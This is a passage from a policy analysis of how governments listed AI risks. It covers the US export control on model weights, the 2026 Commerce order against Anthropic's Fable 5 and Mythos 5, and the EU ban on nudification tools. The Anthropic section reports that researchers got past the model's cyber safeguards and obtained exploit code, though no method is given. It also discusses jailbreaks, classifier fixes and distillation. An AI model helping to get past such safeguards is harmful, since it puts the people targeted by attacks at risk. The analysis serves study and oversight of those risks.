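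BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad. If a French company trained a covered model in France on chips subject to US export rules, the weights became subject to those rules too. Since nearly all advanced chips depend on American technology, few closed models of that size would have fallen outside the rules. Gibson Dunn called the scope "breathtaking" and doubted that foreign developers would learn of the claim or submit to it.

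### A threshold that models had probably already reached

The best estimates suggest that one model had just met the threshold by January 2025, although BIS appears to have believed at the time that none had.

The most likely candidate is Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released on 17 February 2025. Musk had announced in the first days of January that the main stage of its training was complete. xAI did not publish a count of operations, but outside estimates put the total at several times 10²⁶. This is plausible because the company's data centre had about 100,000 H100 chips in operation by September 2024. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, the whole cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days.

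By these figures, training had passed the threshold shortly before BIS adopted the rule. If we count from Grok 3's release instead, the entry took effect five weeks before the technology reached the threshold, but the compliance date came almost three months after.

BIS could have foreseen this when it adopted the figure from the 2023 order. The threshold was then about five times the estimate for GPT-4, the largest known model. Epoch AI found that the computation used to train the largest models was growing at least fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. At that rate, a fivefold lead lasts about 14 months (6 × log₂ 5), so counting from October 2023, it would have run out at the end of 2024.

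An entry that covers no existing product can be reasonable, because it gives companies time to prepare and no one has to withdraw a model that customers already use. But the procedure has to finish before the first covered product appears, and in this case it took up all of the available time.

### Training compute as a measure of danger

BIS called the number of operations used in training "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". Among models built in similar ways at about the same time, those with more training compute usually perform better. The proxy becomes less reliable as methods change. DeepSeek's V3 model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, its training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet V3 did better on many standard tests.

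A week after BIS issued the rule, DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason step by step. In DeepSeek's own tests of mathematics and programming, R1 came close to o1, then OpenAI's best reasoning model on general sale. Such models get part of their ability from the computation they use while answering a question, which a training threshold does not cover. 4E091 would have excluded both V3 and R1 because DeepSeek published their weights. A closed model built the same way would also have fallen outside the entry, because its training would have used only about a thirtieth of the threshold.

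In the rule's preamble, BIS illustrated the danger with a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could help non-experts make weapons. Such specialised models usually need far less computation than a general chatbot, which is presumably why the 2023 order set a much lower reporting threshold for those trained on biological sequences. BIS announced no lower threshold for them in 4E091, so the entry would probably have missed the kind of model BIS used to justify it.

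The main argument for using compute is that developers can calculate it in advance and officials can check the figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. Tests of dangerous abilities come only after training, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. In early 2025, BIS had no agreed test to write into a regulation. A high compute threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford such large training runs.

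These are good reasons to use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look. The 2023 order used it that way, as does the EU's AI Act, which attaches duties to models above a lower threshold. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer has some extra paperwork. 4E091, however, used the same number to determine whether weights could leave the country. BIS would normally have refused a licence to export weights above the threshold to most of the world, and it required nothing for those below. Compute is too rough a measure for a decision with such different consequences.

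### Theft and misuse

BIS worried that Chinese companies would obtain weights through subsidiaries in countries without controls, as they had already done with chips. It considered the risk greater for weights because a copy can reach any country instantly. Anyone who obtains a leading model's weights can use the model without the months and the very large number of chips needed to train it.

The rule's storage conditions addressed theft more directly than its licence requirement, which thieves would ignore. Facilities abroad had to keep covered weights on machines that no other organisation used, vet staff with unescorted access, and limit how fast information could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection within six months, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that only returned answers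 to users.

The trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes when stored at two bytes per weight. A thief could copy it in six months at an average of about 127 kilobytes per second. A popular chatbot sends out much more than that in ordinary use, so the condition would have applied to almost any large service. Facilities had until 15 January 2026 to meet these security conditions. An export rule also has little control over weights that an American developer keeps in the United States, where a foreign intelligence service could still steal them.

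BIS also feared that malicious users would turn better models to biological weapons, cyberattacks or surveillance. But the rule left open two easy ways to use a powerful model. Authorised data centres could let customers send questions to a covered model over the internet. Developers could also publish their weights online without a licence, even though they might have needed one to send the same weights to a single customer in Poland.

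Controlling the weights while leaving online access open makes sense, because a company that runs the model itself can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, while someone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The exemption for published weights is harder to defend on safety grounds. It followed from the long-standing exclusion of published information from US export rules, and it matched the NTIA's advice. But it also made the entry depend on developers everywhere not publishing strong models, because if one company had published such a model, its rivals' weaker ones would have been freed from control.

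### Allies and the timetable

The 18 partners included Germany, Japan and Taiwan, but not Poland, Portugal, Israel or Singapore. Some members of NATO and the EU were therefore in the same middle group as countries the US government regarded as likely smuggling routes. Cyprus, an EU member that was under a US arms embargo, was in the strictest group with China.

Jason Oxman, head of the trade association Information Technology Industry Council, told FedScoop that the chip controls would "fragment global supply chains" and discourage the use of American technology. The exception for partner companies softened the effect of the controls on weights. An American developer could run its model in a secure Polish data centre and sell access to Polish customers, but a Polish company that wanted to hold the weights itself would normally have been refused, whatever its record. BIS justified the country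 groups by how well each government prevented diversion, which individual companies could do little to change.

Oxman also accused the administration of rushing a complex rule without properly consulting industry. BIS issued it one week before President Trump took office. BIS delayed compliance by 120 days so that companies could study the rule and comment. But comments were due on 15 May 2025, the day compliance began, so BIS would have had no time to correct the rule before companies had to follow it.

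The text was hard to follow, and published explanations of it contradicted each other. Gibson Dunn told its clients that BIS would normally approve licences for weights going to partner countries. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reported that BIS would apply a presumption of denial to every application for weights, including those for partner countries.

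### Twenty-two months on the list

Gibson Dunn advised companies in late January 2025 to start preparing, because it expected the new administration to keep much of the framework. BIS announced that it would not keep the framework two or three days before compliance was due, on 12 May according to GAO or 13 May according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

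The Commerce Department said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation", according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. These criticisms concerned the whole rule, which was mostly about chips, and did not settle whether a control on weights alone would have been worth keeping.

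The government had only announced that it would rescind the rule, although headlines said it already had. To repeal a regulation, an agency has to publish another one. BIS sent the White House a rule meant to carry out part of the repeal for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). This was apparently the draft on worldwide chip permits described in Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*. In that article, an official called the draft preliminary, and the Commerce Department said it would not return to the previous administration's "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" framework, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations at the time.

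Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. GAO decided in 2026 that the instruction not to enforce was a rule, and BIS had not submitted it. GAO also accepted the Commerce Department's argument that the planned repeal was not yet open to review, because the department had not taken the steps needed to carry it out.

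From 15 May 2025, anyone who exported covered weights without a licence was breaking the written rule, but officials had orders not to enforce it. BIS could have resumed enforcement by issuing a new instruction, without amending the regulation. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) criticises the agency for dropping the rule before it had a replacement.

BIS replaced the 2025 rule with the remote-access rule, which it filed on 16 November 2026 and which took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule removed entry 4E091 and the claim of jurisdiction over weights trained abroad, according to Holland & Knight. BIS wrote new controls for chips and data centres but no new entry for weights. BIS also confirmed in the same document that it had never enforced the 2025 rule.

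| Date | Event | Days since the intelligence assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2024 | Intelligence assessment | 0 |
| 13 January 2025 | Entry takes effect | 343 |
| 15 May 2025 | Compliance due | 465 |
| 19 November 2026 | Entry removed | 1,018 |

The entry was on the control list for 675 days, a little over 22 months. For the first four months companies did not yet have to comply, and for the remaining 18 they were legally required to comply but BIS did not enforce the requirement. BIS took longer to remove the entry after announcing its end than it had taken to get from the intelligence assessment to the compliance date.

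BIS deleted entry 4E091 without ever enforcing it, 1,018 days after the intelligence assessment. No exporter ever had to apply for a licence under the entry, so anyone measuring when controls start to work should group it with the risks that governments have assessed but not listed. Ending the delay at adoption gives 343 days and makes the entry look like a fairly quick success. Ending it at the compliance date gives 465 days, which is also misleading because it makes the entry look like an EU drug listing. Those listings took between 365 and 505 days, but they produced laws that police could act on.

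## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a control imposed three days after release

In June 2026, entry 4E091 was still in the regulations, but BIS was not enforcing it. The Commerce Department instead controlled two AI models by writing to their developer, the San Francisco company Anthropic. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening. The department dropped the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days.

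### Eighteen days

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block an exchange if it looks like help with a cyberattack.

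| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on voluntary government testing of advanced models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives Lutnick's letter |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
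| 26 June | Lutnick lifts the requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic starts restoring public access |

Simon Willison, a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and published the log in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). According to that log, the control stopped the service a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

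Anthropic says it cut off Americans, which Lutnick had not told it to do, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees that selective compliance was impossible, since people sign up without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting the models down may also have served a political purpose.

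### How a letter can replace a list entry

An ordinary entry describes an item, and everyone who exports that item has to comply. BIS can also send a single company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for certain transactions. Rules that BIS has already published give it this power, so it does not have to publish anything new or ask for comments.

Lutnick relied on section 744.22 of the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the section's controls in January 2021 in an interim final rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. They restrict exports that support military intelligence in China, Russia and a few other countries. Under paragraph (b), BIS may add a licence requirement by informing a company "individually by specific notice". According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export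 Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, BIS can do so whenever it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will be used for military intelligence or diverted to it.

The company needs a licence as soon as it receives the letter, although the control list has not changed. A competitor selling an equally capable model has no new duty. Anthropic could apply for licences through the BIS website, but the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter.

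Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has fairly regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. The letters are confidential, and public rules often follow them. The article calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

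At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order. He explained that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from State, Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick also cited Section 1758, the 2018 provision under which BIS was supposed to list emerging technologies. The U.S. Code allows such letters as interim controls on technology that officials have identified through the interagency process, which includes public notice and comment. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, including whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

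Neither power fits the order well. Section 744.22 needs no public process, but it concerns military intelligence in a short list of countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that the department used it against foreign nationals in general. Section 1758 covers emerging technology for any use but depends on a process that had apparently not taken place. The department could reply that a user in any country might pass the model's answers to Chinese or Russian intelligence, so only a worldwide control would prevent diversion.

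### When access counts as an export

The letter also covered "deemed exports", which had worried security researchers in 2015. US law treats sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The reasoning is that people take know-how with them when they go home. If an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco gives the weights of a controlled model to a Brazilian colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to Brazil by the company. The rule does not apply to sharing with US citizens or permanent residents.

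It is much less clear that answering a Brazilian customer's question is an export. The customer sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, but never sees the weights or the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS's old advice on cloud computing also suggests that this is not an export.

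The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. The essay counters that a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet BIS does not count giving a foreign national that version as a deemed export.

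Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal basis at least plausible. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so a reply that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might qualify. This would support a control on dangerous replies, but Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those replies.

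The order also went further than entry 4E091, which had not restricted online use by foreign customers. The same administration had dropped that entry as a burden on innovation.

No court has ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. It claimed that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that the company dropped the case after access returned.

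### What is documented about the grounds

Reporters obtained copies of the letter within days, so its contents are well established. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia would obtain or use the models. He gave no facts to support this. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the requirement, which applied to "any destination worldwide" until further notice and carried criminal and civil penalties.

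The events behind the letter are harder to establish. Hoefer (2026) observed at the time, in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, that almost everything on the public record was second-hand and that much of it came from people with a stake in the dispute. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) relied on an unnamed official for the government's reasons.

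| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic confirms it; press reports agree |
| Amazon's chief executive took the finding to the White House | Press reports; Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it |
| Officials first asked Anthropic to pause, repair or withdraw a model, and it refused | The official who spoke to Axios, and David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI |
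| A group linked to China had gained access to Mythos | A single source, according to Hoefer; Anthropic says officials never raised it |
| The government had approved Fable 5 before its release | An unnamed person close to Anthropic, in iTnews |

Kessler told the House that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he said such work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's unit for testing AI models. The government published no assessment with the order, so outsiders cannot tell when a competent body first judged the risk.

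The listing delay in the strict sense is therefore unknown. It was three days if counted from the release. But Anthropic says US officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. If those officials had recorded a judgement of the risk before the launch, the delay was longer than three days.

### The government's case and Anthropic's

Sacks presented the order as a reluctant last resort. Rozenshtein quotes him as saying that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that users could bypass the safeguards. Sacks said this resulted in the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

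Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It described the weakness as narrow and said the method had found a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned. It maintained that this made no difference because every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

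Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, having filed for a stock market listing weeks earlier at a valuation above $900 billion. It had also run the tests of other models itself. But more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Hoefer also mentions a security researcher who had seen the underlying work and considered it defensive research. It isn't clear how many of the letter's signatories had seen that work.

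*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, found Anthropic's defence hard to reconcile with its marketing. The company had described such models as exceptionally dangerous, then said that what users could get out of this one was available elsewhere. The two statements are compatible if the bypass gave access to only a small part of what the model can do. But this also gives the government its strongest argument, because once someone has found a small gap in the safeguards of an unusually capable model, officials may reasonably fear that someone else will find a larger one.

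Hoefer describes two tests a government could apply. Under the first, it would control a model only if the model gives an adversary something that other available models do not. If Anthropic's results are right, the reported weakness did not justify the order under this test. Under the second, the government would control any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. In that case, the department should also have written to the makers of comparable models, but according to Rozenshtein it reportedly had no plans to do so. The order is easiest to defend if officials feared abilities that only this model had, but they never published evidence that the bypass could give access to those abilities.

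Some observers suspected another motive because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Mishcon de Reya reports that a federal judge found the government's measures in that dispute appeared designed to punish the company. The dispute isn't evidence of why Lutnick sent this letter.

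### Was it right to act first?

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the case for the order. If officials believe foreigners could use a bypass to obtain dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. Hoefer adds that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late.

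This argument is strongest for weights, because a stolen copy can't be reliably recovered. Fable 5's weights never left Anthropic's control, and the company could watch how people used the model, block requests or close accounts. Some harm would still have been permanent, since no one can recall an attack program that the model has already written. A pause of a few days to examine Amazon's report was therefore defensible. The actual control is harder to justify, because it covered every foreign user and every use, from hacking to translation, and had no end date.

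Anthropic said that Fable 5 had reached hundreds of millions of people. Customers abroad lost access without notice because of a dispute they had no part in. According to the National Law Review, many companies in the United States had connected their software to Anthropic's newest model, sometimes through tools that switch to the latest version automatically, so they had to work out which of their systems used it and whether any foreign employee could reach it.

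The order also weakened some of the defences it was meant to protect. Organisations were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws so they could repair them, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the model's removal set back the cyber capabilities of allied countries. Anthropic's own foreign staff also lost access, and Rozenshtein warned that the government might be shutting out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

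The department could have avoided part of this without acting more slowly. On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, along with a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff. Nothing in the published letters explains why the first order could not have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. He could also have set an expiry date, as Britain does for its temporary drug orders. Without one, the letter would have stayed in force if officials had done nothing.

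### What changed before 30 June

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier stops the specific technique in more than 99% of cases, and that what gets through may be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless programming requests than were blocked before. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users see a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

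According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his first letter.

The company also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable future models, report serious weaknesses and misuse quickly, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that the department dropped the licence requirement in exchange for such commitments.

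Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said the department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say what the department had looked for in its review or what result would have led it to refuse approval.

Officials' conditions for release varied over time. On 12 June the official who spoke to Axios said that the models had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. By 30 June the conditions included Anthropic's promises about later models, which had no bearing on whether Fable 5 was safe then. The four House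 members had asked for the criteria by 26 June. Another developer would learn little from this record about how to avoid such a letter or get one withdrawn.

The end of the licence requirement did not fully restore the earlier position. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to give Mythos 5 to more partners. The Tunisian technology site Noqta reported that Lutnick had reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, though a fuller source would be needed to confirm the wording. Kessler gave a similar warning to the whole industry in July. Under the executive order of 2 June, developers can choose whether to show the government their models before release, but he told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they chose not to.

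## The EU AI Act: a new ban within a year and a high-risk list postponed

Unlike Lutnick's letter, which applied to one company, an entry in the EU's AI Act applies to everyone whose AI system fits its wording. The Act also sets out how the EU can add entries. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU made its first major revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in July 2026. This amendment banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban took effect about eleven months after a scandal over such images. The amendment also postponed the duties for some high-risk AI systems by 16 months and for others by 12 months.

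### How the EU changes each list

The Act was signed on 13 June 2024, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Three parts of the Act work as control lists, and the EU changes each in a different way.

Article 5 lists banned practices. Employers, for example, may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. To add a practice, the EU has to pass a new law. The Commission proposes it, and Parliament and the Council must agree on the text.

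Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. These uses include screening job applications and helping judges interpret the law. Anyone who sells a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, check its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. The same duties apply to AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, which the Act covers in a separate annex.

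The Commission can add a use to Annex III by a delegated act, but only within the eight existing areas. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) explains that the Commission must first assess whether the new use poses at least as great a risk as those already listed. Article 7 gives eleven criteria for this assessment, including how widely people use the system, whether it has already caused harm, whether those affected can avoid it, and how easily someone can reverse its decisions.

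The list already covers AI used to price life and health insurance. If the Commission found that using AI to price home insurance was just as risky, it could try to add that use under essential services. It could not add a system just because it can break into computers, since that ability falls under none of the eight areas. Parliament and the Council would have to create a new area by legislation.

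Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend the period by three more. Under the drug rules, the period is two months, extendable by two. But a change to Annex III, unlike a drug directive, needs no national legislation afterwards.

The third list covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs on this list if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold and can change the threshold by delegated act.

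| List | Effect of an entry | Who can add to it |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, Article 5 | Nobody may sell or use the system for the practice | Parliament and the Council, by legislation |
| High-risk uses, Annex III | Duties before and after sale | The Commission within existing areas; Parliament and the Council for new areas |
| Models with systemic risk, Article 51 | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | The Commission, by decision; most entries follow from the threshold |

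Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of banned practices or Annex III needs amending, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. It does not require the Commission to propose anything. A broader review, which covers new areas for Annex III, is due by August 2028 and every four years after that.

### What the new ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, adds two entries to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

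Almost any capable image generator could produce such pictures if its developer took no precautions, so a ban on every system with that ability would have covered most of the industry. The legislators instead made the ban depend on the provider's intent and precautions. A provider breaks the rule if it offers a system to make such pictures, or if it lacks reasonable safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them without significant technical changes. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the forbidden material.

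| Situation | Who breaks the ban |
|---|---|
| A website offers a tool for undressing people in photographs | The provider, and customers who use it that way |
| A general image generator does this on request and has no filter | The provider, and users who ask for such images |
| A user gets past a generator's up-to-date filter | The user; also the provider if it does nothing reasonable about reported misuse |
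| Someone extensively retrains a downloaded model to undress people and offers the result | The person who retrained it, but probably not the original developer |

The scope of the last case depends largely on how authorities interpret "significant technical modification." Retraining an image model for one narrow task can be quick and cheap, so a developer of open-weight models might have to anticipate such retraining. The preamble takes account of open-source releases when it describes the corrective measures a provider must take, but it does not exempt such releases.

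The safeguards must "reliably prevent" the forbidden output. According to the preamble, they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The preamble gives no figure for "sufficiently". *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) criticises AI laws in general for this omission. It cites tests in which small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. The tests were not on image generators, but a provider that tested its filter with only one wording of each request could badly overestimate how well the filter works.

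The definition also leaves out some of what caused the public anger. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico's reporting, mentions fake images of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. The ban probably would not have covered those images, because it excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are not visible. It also excludes cartoons and pictures of invented people. A narrow definition makes the ban easier to justify as a limit on free expression, and the preamble relies on this argument.

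Testers need an exemption here for the same reason as under the British offence. The preamble allows testers to check whether a system can generate child abuse material, but the exemption depends on defences in national law, which may differ between countries. For intimate images of adults, testers can avoid the problem by using photographs of consenting volunteers.

### Seven years or eleven months

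In June 2019 the technology site Motherboard reported on DeepNude, a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude within seconds. Its creator withdrew it the next day, but copies were already circulating. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) dates the spread of the underlying technology to 2017.

The EU negotiated the AI Act from 2021 to 2024, when such apps were already well known. The legislators required people to label deepfakes but did not ban the tools. In May 2024 they also passed a directive on violence against women, which makes it a crime to create and share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The offence applies to the person who spreads the image, not the company that sells the app. Member states have until June 2027 to put the directive into national law.

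Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* mentions thousands of nude images, including images of minors, while Entrevue writes of millions of sexually explicit ones.

The Commission's proposal for the Digital Omnibus, made in November 2025 before the scandal, did not include the ban. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the ban to the negotiating positions that the Council and Parliament each adopted in March 2026. On 7 May they agreed on a text that included it (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026). Their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July (European Audiovisual Observatory, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026).

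| Count starts at | Time until the ban applied on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Report on DeepNude, June 2019 | 7 years and 5 months |
| Grok scandal, winter of 2025–26 | About 11 months |
| Council and Parliament positions, March 2026 | 8 to 9 months |
| Agreement on the text, 7 May 2026 | 209 days |
| Signature, 8 July 2026 | 147 days |
| Entry into force, 27 July 2026 | 128 days |

None of these is a listing delay in the strict sense. The regulation's preamble describes the risk as "severe" but cites no separate assessment by a competent body. It is fair to call the legislative work fast, but people had already known about the harm for more than six years when it began.

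### Why the ban moved quickly

The ban benefited from being part of the Omnibus, which was already under way and had a deadline. Unless the Omnibus took effect before 2 August 2026, many high-risk duties would begin that day, which most governments and much of industry wanted to avoid. Parliament and the Council therefore had a strong reason to finish on time. They set the Omnibus to take effect three days after publication instead of the usual twenty, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. A separate proposal for the ban would have had no deadline, and the Commission would have had to write it first.

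The drafters could also reuse existing law. They took the definition of child abuse material from a 2011 directive, and the 2024 directive had already described sexual deepfakes. The entry depends on what a system produces, so they did not need a technical measure such as TPP or training compute. A developer cannot escape the entry by changing the type of network, whereas a seller could have done so under the American entry on satellite images.

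Few people had a legitimate interest in opposing the ban. Companies with general image generators had to add safeguards, but many already had some, and the final text requires only reasonable measures. Politicians were among the victims. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to sexual deepfakes. The study appeared in October, after the EU had adopted the ban, so it did not cause the vote, but many members must have known of such cases earlier. The figure of 50 needs care because it includes people whose names appeared beside links to undressing apps. The study found manipulated sexual images still online for eight members, all women.

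The EU chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. By contrast, the older 2024 directive gives countries about three years to change their own laws. The ban became binding less than five months after it was signed, before the directive's deadline.

Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped write the ban, told Entrevue that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem through its rules for online platforms. He decided to "tackle the technology behind it" instead. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later argued similarly that removing images after the harm is done is far from sufficient, according to the Romanian news article *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*.

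### Who enforces it

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, including Grok on X. National authorities supervise most other undressing tools, and member states should have appointed them by August 2025. UA.News reports that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none when the ban began, and that the appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. According to The Brussels Times, Belgium has chosen its postal and telecommunications regulator for the central role, but its parliament has not passed the necessary law or set a date for a vote.

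The weakest part of the enforcement system therefore covers the sites where most of the harm occurs. Shultz and colleagues found that most such images are on small websites, often run from outside the EU. They criticise EU law for relying on victims to find and report the images, and for setting no fixed deadline for removal. Newly enacted British and American rules set a deadline of 48 hours. The think tank wants search engines, app stores, payment companies and web hosts to share responsibility, since a site without customers or payments is hard to keep running.

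On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep undressing apps from spreading through their services, The Brussels Times reported. It did so under its powers over large platforms, not under the new ban. It also published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had final guidance on which safeguards were adequate.

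Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, expects the ban to make such images harder to produce and to push large companies to think more about safeguards. This modest prediction is probably sound. The ban gives authorities a clear case against a company with offices and assets in Europe, but an anonymous operator abroad has much less to lose.

### The high-risk list before its duties apply

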